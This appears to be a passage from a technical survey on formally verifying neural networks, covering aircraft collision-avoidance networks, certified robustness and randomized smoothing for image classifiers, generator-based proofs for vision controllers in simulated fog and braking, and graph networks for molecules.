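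The aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end, so a violation here does not mean a collision. At 28.5 feet per second, no network could satisfy the property from these starting conditions. Even if the pilot immediately applies the strongest upward acceleration in the model, a third of gravity, the aircraft comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds.

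Other benchmarks show that properties that appear to hold in simulation can be hard to prove. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which can start anywhere within a given range. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor's controller works and CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, but JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. No tool proved the full spacecraft benchmark, where the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance to the target. The spacecraft appeared stable in CORA's simulations, but the set of possible positions CORA computed grew too large to prove anything.

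Switching between networks is another obstacle. CORA and JuliaReach do not support it as a standard feature, so their developers wrote special code for VerticalCAS. An engineer would probably have to do similar work before trying to verify a system like ACAS Xu with any of these tools.

### Whether the networks have flown

The verification results concern research prototypes. Bak and Tran describe the ACAS Xu networks as a compression of an early prototype, and HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are simplified versions for research. Bak and colleagues call ACAS Xu "flight-tested", but the term refers to the system, whose developers had concentrated on the lookup table, and does not establish that the neural networks have been flown or certified.

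Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that collision-avoidance networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless their safety can be exhaustively verified. Bak and Tran's counterexamples rule out a proof of safety for the original networks over their full range of speeds.

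## Image inputs and the small regions that certificates cover

Engineers usually prove that an image classifier is locally robust around a set of test images. They might prove a collision-avoidance network correct over its whole domain, but they cannot do this for an image classifier because they have no rule that gives the right label for every input.

### What certified accuracy measures

The usual limit δ applies to each number in the image separately. Researchers call the largest change in any single number the ℓ∞ distance between two images. The images within distance δ of a test image form a *ball*, which is box-shaped under this distance. A δ of 2/255 lets each number go up or down by at most two of its 256 brightness levels, which few people would notice.

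Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at the stated δ. Standard accuracy is the share classified correctly, whether or not they are proved robust. The table, from Ladner and colleagues, gives both for the six classifiers that Kaulen tested. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200.

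| Images and δ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
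| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The unfinished cases make some of these figures hard to compare. If every unfinished property of the wide network at 2/255 turned out to be true, its certified accuracy would rise from 60.28% to 74.61%. The narrower network could reach at most 72.62%. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not establish which network is more robust.

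Easier verification comes with a large loss of accuracy. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, list 99.37% as the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the time, while the networks trained for 8/255 mislabel more than 40% of unaltered images. Certified robustness also varies greatly with the random seed used in training, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), so results for a single network are weak evidence about a training method.

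### How much of the input domain the balls cover

A ball of radius 8/255 is at most 16/255 wide in each of the 3,072 directions. It therefore fills at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

of the CIFAR-10 input domain. If a verifier certified all 10,000 test images, the balls would fill at most 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of it. Even property 3 of ACAS Xu takes up one part in 40 million of its box.

Volume is arguably the wrong measure, though, because most of the input domain consists of images that look like random noise, and a proof that ignores them loses nothing of practical value. On this view, the certified balls should be judged by how many realistic images they cover.

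Many researchers believe that realistic images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. The number of variables needed to describe a collection of images is its *intrinsic dimension*. For example, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) discusses 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the intrinsic dimension should be three.

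For ordinary photographs nobody knows the variables, but researchers can estimate how many there are from the distances between similar images. On a surface with d dimensions, the number of images within distance r of a given image grows roughly like rᵈ. With 20 dimensions, doubling the distance includes about a million times as many images, so an image's nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. If the two nearest are at distances T₁ and T₂, the method Pope and colleagues used estimates the dimension as 1/ln(T₂/T₁), so a second neighbour 5% farther away than the first gives an estimate of about 20. In practice they used between 3 and 20 neighbours and combined the results from many images.

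This gave 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually read as 150,528 numbers each. Even after these steep reductions, the domain is still large. Dividing each of 40 dimensions into only ten steps produces 10⁴⁰ cells, which would take a computer more than 10²⁶ years to check at a million cells a second.

The lowest estimate for CIFAR-10 is 13 dimensions, which gives 10¹³ cells. The same computer could check them in about four months. It would need about three trillion years with the estimate of 26 dimensions, which differs only in the number of neighbours used. Even with 13 dimensions, 10,000 certificates that each covered a whole cell would cover one cell in a billion.

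The dimension estimates are uncertain. Pope and colleagues tested their method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates were close to ten. They could not check whether real photographs satisfy the method's assumptions. In the 2025 survey, eight estimators gave between 3.5 and 26 dimensions for the sculpted face. For images of the handwritten digit 1, they gave between 8 and 85, although seven of the eight estimates were below 16.

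A verifier would also need a description of the surface, not just an estimate of its dimension. Camera noise changes pixels independently, which moves an image off the surface in thousands of directions. A proof restricted to the surface would therefore not cover a slightly noisy photograph. Local robustness covers such noise as long as it stays within δ.

### What the certificates imply about new images

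Engineers want to know whether the network is robust around every relevant image, but they can check only a sample. If new images come from the same source as the test images, certified accuracy is an estimate of how often the network will classify a new image correctly and robustly. The estimate is statistical, so it does not prove anything about a particular new image.

An operator could also run the verifier on each new image as it arrives. A successful proof would show that the network's label is stable, but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers by checking them against labels that people have given the test images, and a new image has no such label. The check may also be too slow, as a car cannot wait 1,000 seconds to learn whether its reading of a road sign is stable.

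### Randomized smoothing

Most verifiers analyse a network layer by layer, which becomes expensive for large images. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture. It certifies a new classifier built from the original one by majority vote. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe the standard procedure:

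1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the network on a first batch of 100 copies and choose the commonest label.
3. Run it on a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and count how many receive that label.
4. Use the count to calculate a lower limit p on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above ½, certify the label within a radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

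Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. The radius R is an ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "cat", then p is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29, and R is about 0.57.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. When someone alters the image, the cloud moves with it and some of the votes change. The formula describes the worst case, in which the network's "cat" region ends in a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If that region contains a share p of the cloud, its boundary is exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre, and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Saremi and Srivastava (2020) note in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*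 that the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier with two labels, whose boundary is flat.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, so a system that runs the original network once per image does not have this guarantee. Sampling error also gives each certificate in this procedure a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image.

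The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is only about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, where σ was at most 0.5, ordinary smoothing could not certify any image at a radius of 2. A larger σ raises the limit but makes the copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the average certified radius from 0.48 to 0.73 but reduced accuracy from 67.0% to 57.2%.

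Saremi and Srivastava's geometric picture helps explain this drawback. In high dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie about σ√d from the original image, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, that distance is about 14. To certify an image of a cat within a radius of 0.57, the network has to recognise the cat in copies about 14 away. Saremi and Srivastava suggest removing the noise from each copy before classifying it.

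### Why larger images get weaker guarantees

If every number in an image of d numbers changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d. A certificate with ℓ2 radius R therefore covers all ℓ∞ changes up to R/√d. With R = 0.57, that is about 2.6 brightness levels for a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.4 of a level for an ImageNet image. Stored images change by whole levels, so the ImageNet certificate does not cover a one-level change to every number, though it does cover one-level changes to about 21,000 of the 150,528 numbers.

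Other kinds of noise might be expected to do better, but Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that they can't improve the basic rate. They consider the ℓp distance, which raises each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. (This p is unrelated to the share of the vote.) The larger p is, the more the biggest changes count, and ℓ∞ is the extreme case. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

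d^(1/p − 1/2).

For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d, the same loss as with Gaussian noise. Noise drawn uniformly from a box does worse, with a loss of 1/d.

The proof uses a network whose output depends only on the sum of all d numbers. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so it typically changes the sum by about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every number shifts the sum by εd, since nothing cancels. The attack succeeds once this shift is a few times larger than the noise, which requires an ε of only a few times σ/√d.

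This limit applies to what anyone can conclude from the vote shares, so a particular network may be more robust than its certificate shows. Smoothing can still give weaker certificates than direct verification, even on small images. To cover ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it needs an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. Even at the smaller radius of 1.5, the three versions of ordinary smoothing that Xia and colleagues tested certified at most 25% of images, compared with 35.49% at 8/255 for the best network in the table above. The comparison is rough because the networks and test samples differ.

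Kumar and colleagues find no such loss for the ℓ2 distance itself, while Xia and colleagues say that the ℓ2 radius also shrinks like 1/√d. They disagree because they hold different quantities fixed. The limit that Xia and colleagues quote is 1/√d times the radius of a ball containing nearly all the noise. For a fixed noise level σ, that radius grows like √d, so the two factors cancel. The limit falls in their graph because they set σ to 1/√d, which means less noise per pixel in larger images.

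### Attempts to soften the limit

Xia and colleagues split each image into two smaller ones, each made from one diagonal of every two-by-two block of pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so each half still shows most of the scene. They smooth the halves separately and add the votes. If the leading label gets the same share p of the votes in both halves, the certified radius is √2 times that of ordinary smoothing at the same σ and p.

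With a program that removes noise before classification, this raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet. The gain depends on the training method and the radius, and in one CIFAR-10 comparison it was only 0.1 percentage points. A factor of √2 is also small compared with √d, which is about 388 for ImageNet.

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal, 2023) reviews two other approaches. One reduces the number of dimensions before smoothing, on the assumption that images lie near a simpler surface. The other, double sampling, takes a second vote with a different noise distribution. Its developers proved that it can certify ℓ2 radii that grow like √d, which would cancel the loss for ℓ∞. The second vote provides information that the basic method lacks, but it adds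 computation to a method that already requires a lot.

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce that computation. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes and calibrates its predictions on other images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* also aims to avoid heavy sampling. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes substitute certificates that take less computation and have "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average over many images but not necessarily for each one. A user who needs a guarantee for a particular image would still need the full procedure.

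A certificate can also be false if the system discards noisy copies on which the network is unsure and counts only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that putting the share of the remaining votes into the usual formula can give too large a radius, because the share of copies discarded varies as the image changes. In their one-dimensional example, the formula certifies a radius of 0.19 although the label changes only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives the correct radius of 0.1. They found the same kind of failure in a published confidence filter.

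### Robustness at every input

A classifier cannot be robust everywhere, because it has boundaries between labels, so images are certified one at a time. At δ = 8/255, for example, each step can change a pixel value by up to 8 levels. No value has to change by more than 255 levels, so 32 steps can turn any CIFAR-10 image into any other. If no step changed the label, an image of a cat and an image of a truck would have the same label.

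*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines robustness as a limit on how far outputs can differ between nearby inputs, much as Katz and colleagues did. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* allows the label to change where the network's confidence is low. Both definitions still require comparing two unknown inputs, which takes a lot of computation.

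Another approach builds the check into the classifier. Suppose the gap between the highest score and any other score can change by at most L per unit of distance. If the smallest gap for an image is g, the label cannot change within a distance of g/L. Computing g/L takes little time once L is known, so the system can mark each answer as certified or not, leaving images near a boundary uncertified.

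This check depends on a correct L and correct code. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations. Some implementations estimated L with power iteration, a repeated approximation that can stop below the true value and make the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct.

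### Changes outside the ball

Local robustness is most useful against an attacker who can slightly alter an image before the network receives it. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences tested only against known attacks. A certificate covers every change within its radius, including small amounts of sensor noise and changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

However, an attacker does not have to stay inside the ball. A sticker that turns a patch of five by five pixels from black to white changes 75 input values by their full range, an ℓ2 distance of about 8.7. That is far larger than any radius in these experiments, although the patch covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. This gap between the attacks people study and those they may face is one reason security claims need more than a robustness certificate. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply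 that a model is secure.

Harmless changes can be just as large when measured in pixel values. If a camera moves enough to shift the picture sideways by one pixel, a pixel value at the edge of a black tyre against a white wall can change by 255 levels. Fog and nightfall can also change much of the picture by more than 8/255. These changes need not alter what the image shows, but a small ℓ∞ ball excludes them.

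A traffic sign classifier can lose accuracy when it is used in another country. For a set of classifiers in VNN-COMP 2026, developers trained one network on photographs of German signs and tested it on signs from other countries, keeping only the types that also occur in Germany. It classified 96.45% of the German images correctly, but only 88.17% of the Belgian ones and 81.50% of the Chinese ones. Nobody could have predicted this drop from certificates for the German photographs, because each certificate covers only slight variations of a single photograph.

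## Replacing pixels with a few physical parameters

Fog moves an image far outside any pixel ball that a verifier can handle, but it doesn't change the pixels independently. If one number, such as the density of the fog, determined the whole image, a verifier would only have to consider the possible values of that number. Engineers can arrange this by putting an image-generating function g in front of the network f and verifying f(g(s)), whose only inputs are the few quantities in s. The effective input dimension then falls from thousands to perhaps one or five, but the proof covers only the images that g can generate.

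### One number for the strength of the fog

Ghalan and colleagues used about the simplest possible g in their study of steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They fixed the simulated camera at one position on the road, called a pose, and rendered the scene twice, once in clear weather and once in fog. They then defined a family of blends between the two images:

x(s) = clear + s(fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

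At s = 0 this is the clear image, and at s = 1 it is the foggy one. Similar families of images cover night and low sun. The highway networks read colour images of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, but in this problem only s varies.

They used CROWN, a bound propagation method, to bound how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image, and split the range of s into 16 pieces at each pose. With only four pieces, the bound for one case was 7% above the allowed limit.

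They verified four networks, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial. In each pair, one network was trained to drive only in clear conditions and the other in all four conditions. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Each was a "student" trained to imitate a larger network, because verifying the larger one would have taken too much computation.

### From lane width to a steering limit

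A bound on steering is useful only if we know how much steering error the car can tolerate. The simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δ, the car's heading drifts steadily, and its sideways displacement grows with the square of the time:

y = v²T²Δ / (2L).

Here v is the speed (8.94 metres per second, or 20 mph), L is the distance between the axles (3.005 metres), and T is how long the error lasts. With T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres. The networks output steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

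All of these numbers except T are measurements or settings. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T on the highway, using the steering error at which laps began to leave the lane, and kept the same value for the arterial. The highway verdicts would be the same for any T in a range whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The tolerance also falls sharply as speed rises. With the same T, the tolerance at 60 mph, a more usual highway speed, would be a ninth as large, or about 0.0013.

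They compared the average steering change over all poses along the road with the tolerance, because a brief error in one direction followed by one in the other hardly changes the car's path. They first tried using the worst image, but that rejected networks that drove well.

### Where proof and driving agreed

They drove three laps for each network and condition, always with the condition at full strength. The clear condition itself tells us nothing about the proof method, since the steering change from clear to clear is zero by definition. The other 12 cases came out as follows:

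| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane; proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; proved |

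All six highway cases agree, including the clear-trained network's success in fog, which was absent from its training data. The fitted value of T came from the same highway, which makes this agreement less impressive. The arterial is a fairer test, and four of its six cases agree.

In the two cases that disagree, the network drove cleanly in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it because it bounds each pose separately and then averages the worst cases. This lets the strength of the fog differ from pose to pose. Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strengths that pushed the average steering to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose bounds did not cause the failures to certify. But the strength stays the same throughout a lap, and no single strength took this network beyond the tolerance.

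Real fog can be patchy, which is a reason to ask the stricter question, but it seems unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the pattern that always pushes the car the same way. The same bounds could also answer the narrower question, about fog of uniform strength, with almost no extra computation. For each of the 16 pieces of the range, we would average the bounds over all the poses and then take the largest of the 16 averages. This would be a valid bound for any uniform fog, though it might still be too loose to certify the network.

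### The failure between two tests

A stronger disturbance doesn't always have a larger effect on a network, so testing only the two ends of a range can miss a worse case in the middle. On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering change in full fog was 0.69 of the tolerance, so the network would have passed a check at full strength alone. At s = 0.41, the change reached 1.01, just above the tolerance. With low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength but 1.87 at s = 0.60.

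Ghalan and colleagues also attribute the car's actual failures to these intermediate values, which is harder to accept. The car left the lane even though every lap used full strength, where the calculated change was within the tolerance. The verifier correctly rejected both cases, but the car seems to have failed for a different reason. Averaging over the lap may have hidden a large error in a corner, since about three-quarters of the arterial is straight. Nobody has yet driven the car at s = 0.41 or s = 0.60.

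The 1.01 is also too close to the limit to be conclusive, since shortening T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring it back under. The low-sun result is much more robust, because T would have to fall to about 1.35 seconds before 1.87 became acceptable.

Blending a clear image with a foggy one also doesn't reproduce real fog. In the standard model of fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog lets through 80% of the contrast of a nearby lane marking and 10% of a distant one. Fog of half the density would let through 89% and 32%, but a half-and-half blend gives 90% and 55%. The distant marking is therefore much easier to see in the blend than in any real fog that dimmed the near one by the same amount. The mismatch is even more obvious with low sun, because real shadows move with the sun, while blending only fades them in.

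They tried a physically meaningful formula for fog. It matched CARLA's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it partly at random and two fixed images cannot represent that randomness.

The study shows that a proof over one physical parameter is feasible. Each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving it in simulation. Everything took place in a simulator and the networks controlled only the steering, so the results don't establish that a real car would be safe in fog. The networks may also be hard to reproduce. When the researchers trained 16 more for the arterial in all four conditions and applied a stricter driving test, none passed.

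### Letting a second network draw the images

Blending two images works when one quantity changes and the camera stays put. To follow a moving vehicle, g has to produce an image for every position the vehicle could reach. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a neural network to do this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

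The controller being verified takes a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the aircraft's wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, then steers by the rule −0.74p − 0.44θ. The image generator is from a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN). It is trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real, and it is "conditional" because it takes the aircraft's state, here p and θ, as input. It also takes two extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

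The proof then works much like the forward analysis of collision avoidance. Sydney Katz and colleagues divided the values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering over all positions in the cell and all values of the latent variables, and the tool calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a narrow region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

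They had to simplify the generator. Their first version used layers that most verifiers could not handle, so they trained a plainer ReLU network to imitate it. The generator also drew odd images when the latent variables were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This is a reasonable way to exclude faulty images, but it removes 36% of the latent square, and a proof over the rest doesn't cover any good images in the removed part.

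The taxiing network became the basis of LinearizeNN, one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. Verifiers check whether the network's output stays close to a simple linear formula within each region of the inputs. If it does, other tools can analyse the formula in place of the network. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 instances.

### From taxiing to emergency braking

The runway images are tiny and look very similar. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, moved on to 32-by-32-pixel images for a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. Their generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four latent variables as inputs. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells.

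The earlier method proved nothing on the braking problem. A slow car moves much less than the length of a cell in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but the tool rounds the set of reachable states up to whole cells, so it adds another cell at every step. Eventually even a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle appears able to hit it. Cai and colleagues reduced the rounding by joining up to three steps into one large network. On the taxiing problem, joining two steps cut the final set of reachable cells from 661 to 240. On the braking problem, the method with three joined steps proved 2,669 cells safe and simulation found failures in 3,463, which left 3,868 undecided.

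The controller was easier to verify when it updated less often. Cutting the rate from 20 updates a second to 5 reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, although the number of cells with failures rose by 4.4%. An engineer might accept that tradeoff, but the design that drives best may not be the easiest to prove safe.

The latent variables in this proof could vary by only ±0.01. If they were drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, as is common, all four would fall within that range about once in 250 million draws. The proof would then cover little more than one image for each distance. The cGAN benchmark in the verifiers' competition has the same five inputs and tests whether a second network's estimate of the distance in the generated image roughly matches the distance given to the generator.

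*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has since settled every cell for the greyscale generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, about 1,030 of them for the cells that the earlier method had left open. Most of the failures are weak evidence about the network, because in about 32% of the grid the car starts with too little room to stop even under the strongest braking in the model. That braking is 7.93 metres per second squared, so a car at speed v needs v²/15.86 metres to stop.

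They also replaced the cGAN generator with a "world model" in which each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as the lighting, that the simulator recorded when it rendered the training images. A cGAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so a range of ±0.01 doesn't correspond to any range of weather or light. A proof over a box of the world model's variables covers a stated range of conditions, which an engineer can compare with the operational design domain (ODD).

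With colour images, the new method decided more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and most of the rest had not yet been analysed. To make this possible, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance from the image. The original part uses attention, a transformer operation that is hard to bound. In a trial of about ten hours, they verified 120 cells with the simpler replacement but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The replacement was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

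Their proofs also let the conditions change freely at every step, as the steering proof let fog change at every pose. The light could go from bright to dark and back 20 times a second. Proofs that hold under such changes are stronger, but some may fail only because of scenes that never happen.

### Camera movements and learned distortions

When the scene is a known solid object, geometry can replace a trained generator. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms, and a program can calculate the view from any camera position in them. In each property, the camera can move along one axis or turn about one, so varying a single number produces all the images.

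But the benchmark doesn't give that number to the verifier. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers calculated the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and used those as the limits, which turns one varying number back into 5,376. The resulting box contains many images that no camera position would produce. If an edge sweeps across ten pixels as the camera moves, the pixels change in order, but the box also allows every other combination of light and dark. Wider movements add more of these false images, which is probably why the benchmark's movements are so tiny.

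Covering a centimetre of movement along one axis with intervals of that size (10⁻⁵ metres either way) would take 500 proofs, which is feasible. But a real camera can move along three axes and turn about three, and covering all six parameters together with 500 intervals each would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ proofs.

Some changes have no convenient formula, but researchers can train a network to imitate them. In the distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a short code for a distortion, and returns the distorted digit. The distortion is shear, which slants the digit. The verifier keeps the original digit fixed and checks that a classifier still gives the right answer as the code varies within a small ball. Ladner and colleagues list 792 inputs for this benchmark, and 784 of them are the digit's pixels, so presumably only eight vary.

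Shear is easy to write as a formula, which makes it a good test of the method but not a reason to use it. The method is more attractive for changes that nobody can express as a formula, such as the difference between two cameras, but it is much harder to check that the generator has learned those changes correctly.

### How close the generated images are to real ones

All of these proofs show that the controller behaves properly on every image that g produces, but a real camera may produce others. Cai and colleagues state that safety with their generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces.

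Sydney Katz and colleagues measured the gap with the verifier. For each training image, they searched all values of the latent variables for the closest image the generator could produce at the same p and θ. The generator's *recall* is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. They found that one candidate generator had learned to draw only the stretches of runway between centreline dashes. A proof using that generator would not have covered images in which a dash is visible.

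The images used to calculate recall came from 200 metres of one simulated runway, so we could not infer from a high recall how the controller would perform with skid marks, on a wet surface or at another airport.

Another approach is to compare generated images with simulator images held out of training. Akinwande and colleagues used structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and falls as their patterns diverge. For the colour braking images, their model scored 0.823 and the earlier generator 0.489. For the taxiing images, their model scored 0.904 and the generator in the original proof, which is about the same size, scored 0.849. The new models are clearly better, but a score of 0.823 still leaves visible differences. These scores are also averages, whereas a proof is supposed to cover the worst case.

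Visual similarity to real images may be the wrong target. The fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues rejected produced plausible images, but the network responded to them quite differently. A more relevant test is to compare the controller's outputs on real and generated images of the same state. Sydney Katz's team and Akinwande's both compared their networks' estimates this way, though only on samples.

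In principle, a proof could allow for the gap between generated and real images. If every real image lies within a distance ε of some image that g can produce, then a controller that behaves properly on everything within ε of the generated images also behaves properly on every real image. Sydney Katz and colleagues proposed combining generated variation with pixel noise in this way as future work.

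One difficulty is that ε has to hold for all real images, but we can only measure it on some. Another is that the extra noise brings back the thousands of independent pixels that g was meant to remove. Akinwande and colleagues' best colour model has a typical error of at least 15 brightness levels out of 256 per pixel value. Certified image classifiers already lose much of their accuracy at 8 levels, well below that error.

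Counterexamples transfer to the real world more easily than proofs do. If a verifier finds that the car fails to stop at a certain distance in a certain light, an engineer can recreate those conditions on a test track and check whether the real car fails too. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in world models transferred to real systems. Recreating the conditions is easiest when the latent variables are physical quantities, because an engineer can't reproduce a cGAN latent variable that has no clear physical meaning.

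## Certifying networks that read molecules and other graphs

A verifier can replace thousands of pixels with a few physical parameters when those parameters vary smoothly, but molecules change in discrete steps. Chemists describe a molecule as a graph, in which the atoms are *nodes* and the bonds are *edges* that join them. Turning one molecule into another means adding, removing or replacing an atom or a bond. The input domain is therefore a collection of separate graphs of different sizes, rather than the box used in the earlier examples.

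### How a graph network reads a molecule

A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's element and charge. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' numbers, combines them by adding, averaging or taking the largest, and uses the result to update its own. Researchers call this *message passing*. With addition, a typical layer computes

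h′(v) = ReLU(W₁h(v) + W₂ Σ h(u) + b),

where h(v) holds the numbers at node v and the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. The weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b are the same at every node, so one network can read graphs of any size.

Messages between neighbouring atoms can help a network distinguish molecules that have the same atoms but different bonds. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbons, one oxygen and six hydrogens. Chemists usually leave the hydrogens out of the graph, so ethanol is the chain C–C–O and dimethyl ether is C–O–C. Suppose each carbon starts with the number 1 and each oxygen with 2, so both molecules sum to 4. Each atom then adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. Ethanol's atoms become 2, 4 and 3, which sum to 9, and the ether's become 3, 4 and 3, which sum to 10.

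After K layers, a node's numbers depend on everything up to K edges away. A *node classifier* labels one node from its final numbers. A *graph classifier* labels the whole graph, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. It usually first adds or averages the final numbers over all nodes, a step called readout.

### Counting the graphs

A graph with 30 nodes has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of nodes, and each pair either has an edge or doesn't. That allows 2⁴³⁵, or about 10¹³¹, graphs. Local robustness for graphs limits how many edges may change instead of how far each number may move. With at most three changes, the number of graphs to check is

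1 + 435 + 94,395 + 13,624,345 = 13,719,176.

A graph with 30 nodes has 435 pairs of nodes, and adding or removing the edge between up to three of these pairs gives about 13.7 million graphs. A computer that runs the network on 10,000 graphs a second can check them all in 23 minutes, which proves whether any of these changes alters the network's prediction. Changing exactly ten pairs gives about 6 × 10¹⁹ graphs, which would take the same computer 190 million years.

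Most of these graphs are not molecules, since atoms can form only so many bonds. In 2012, Jean-Louis Reymond's group at the University of Bern published GDB-17, a database of 166 billion possible molecules with up to 17 non-hydrogen atoms, drawn from carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur and the halogens. The same computer could run a network on all of them in about 193 days, which would be enough to verify any property that concerns one molecule at a time for the whole list.

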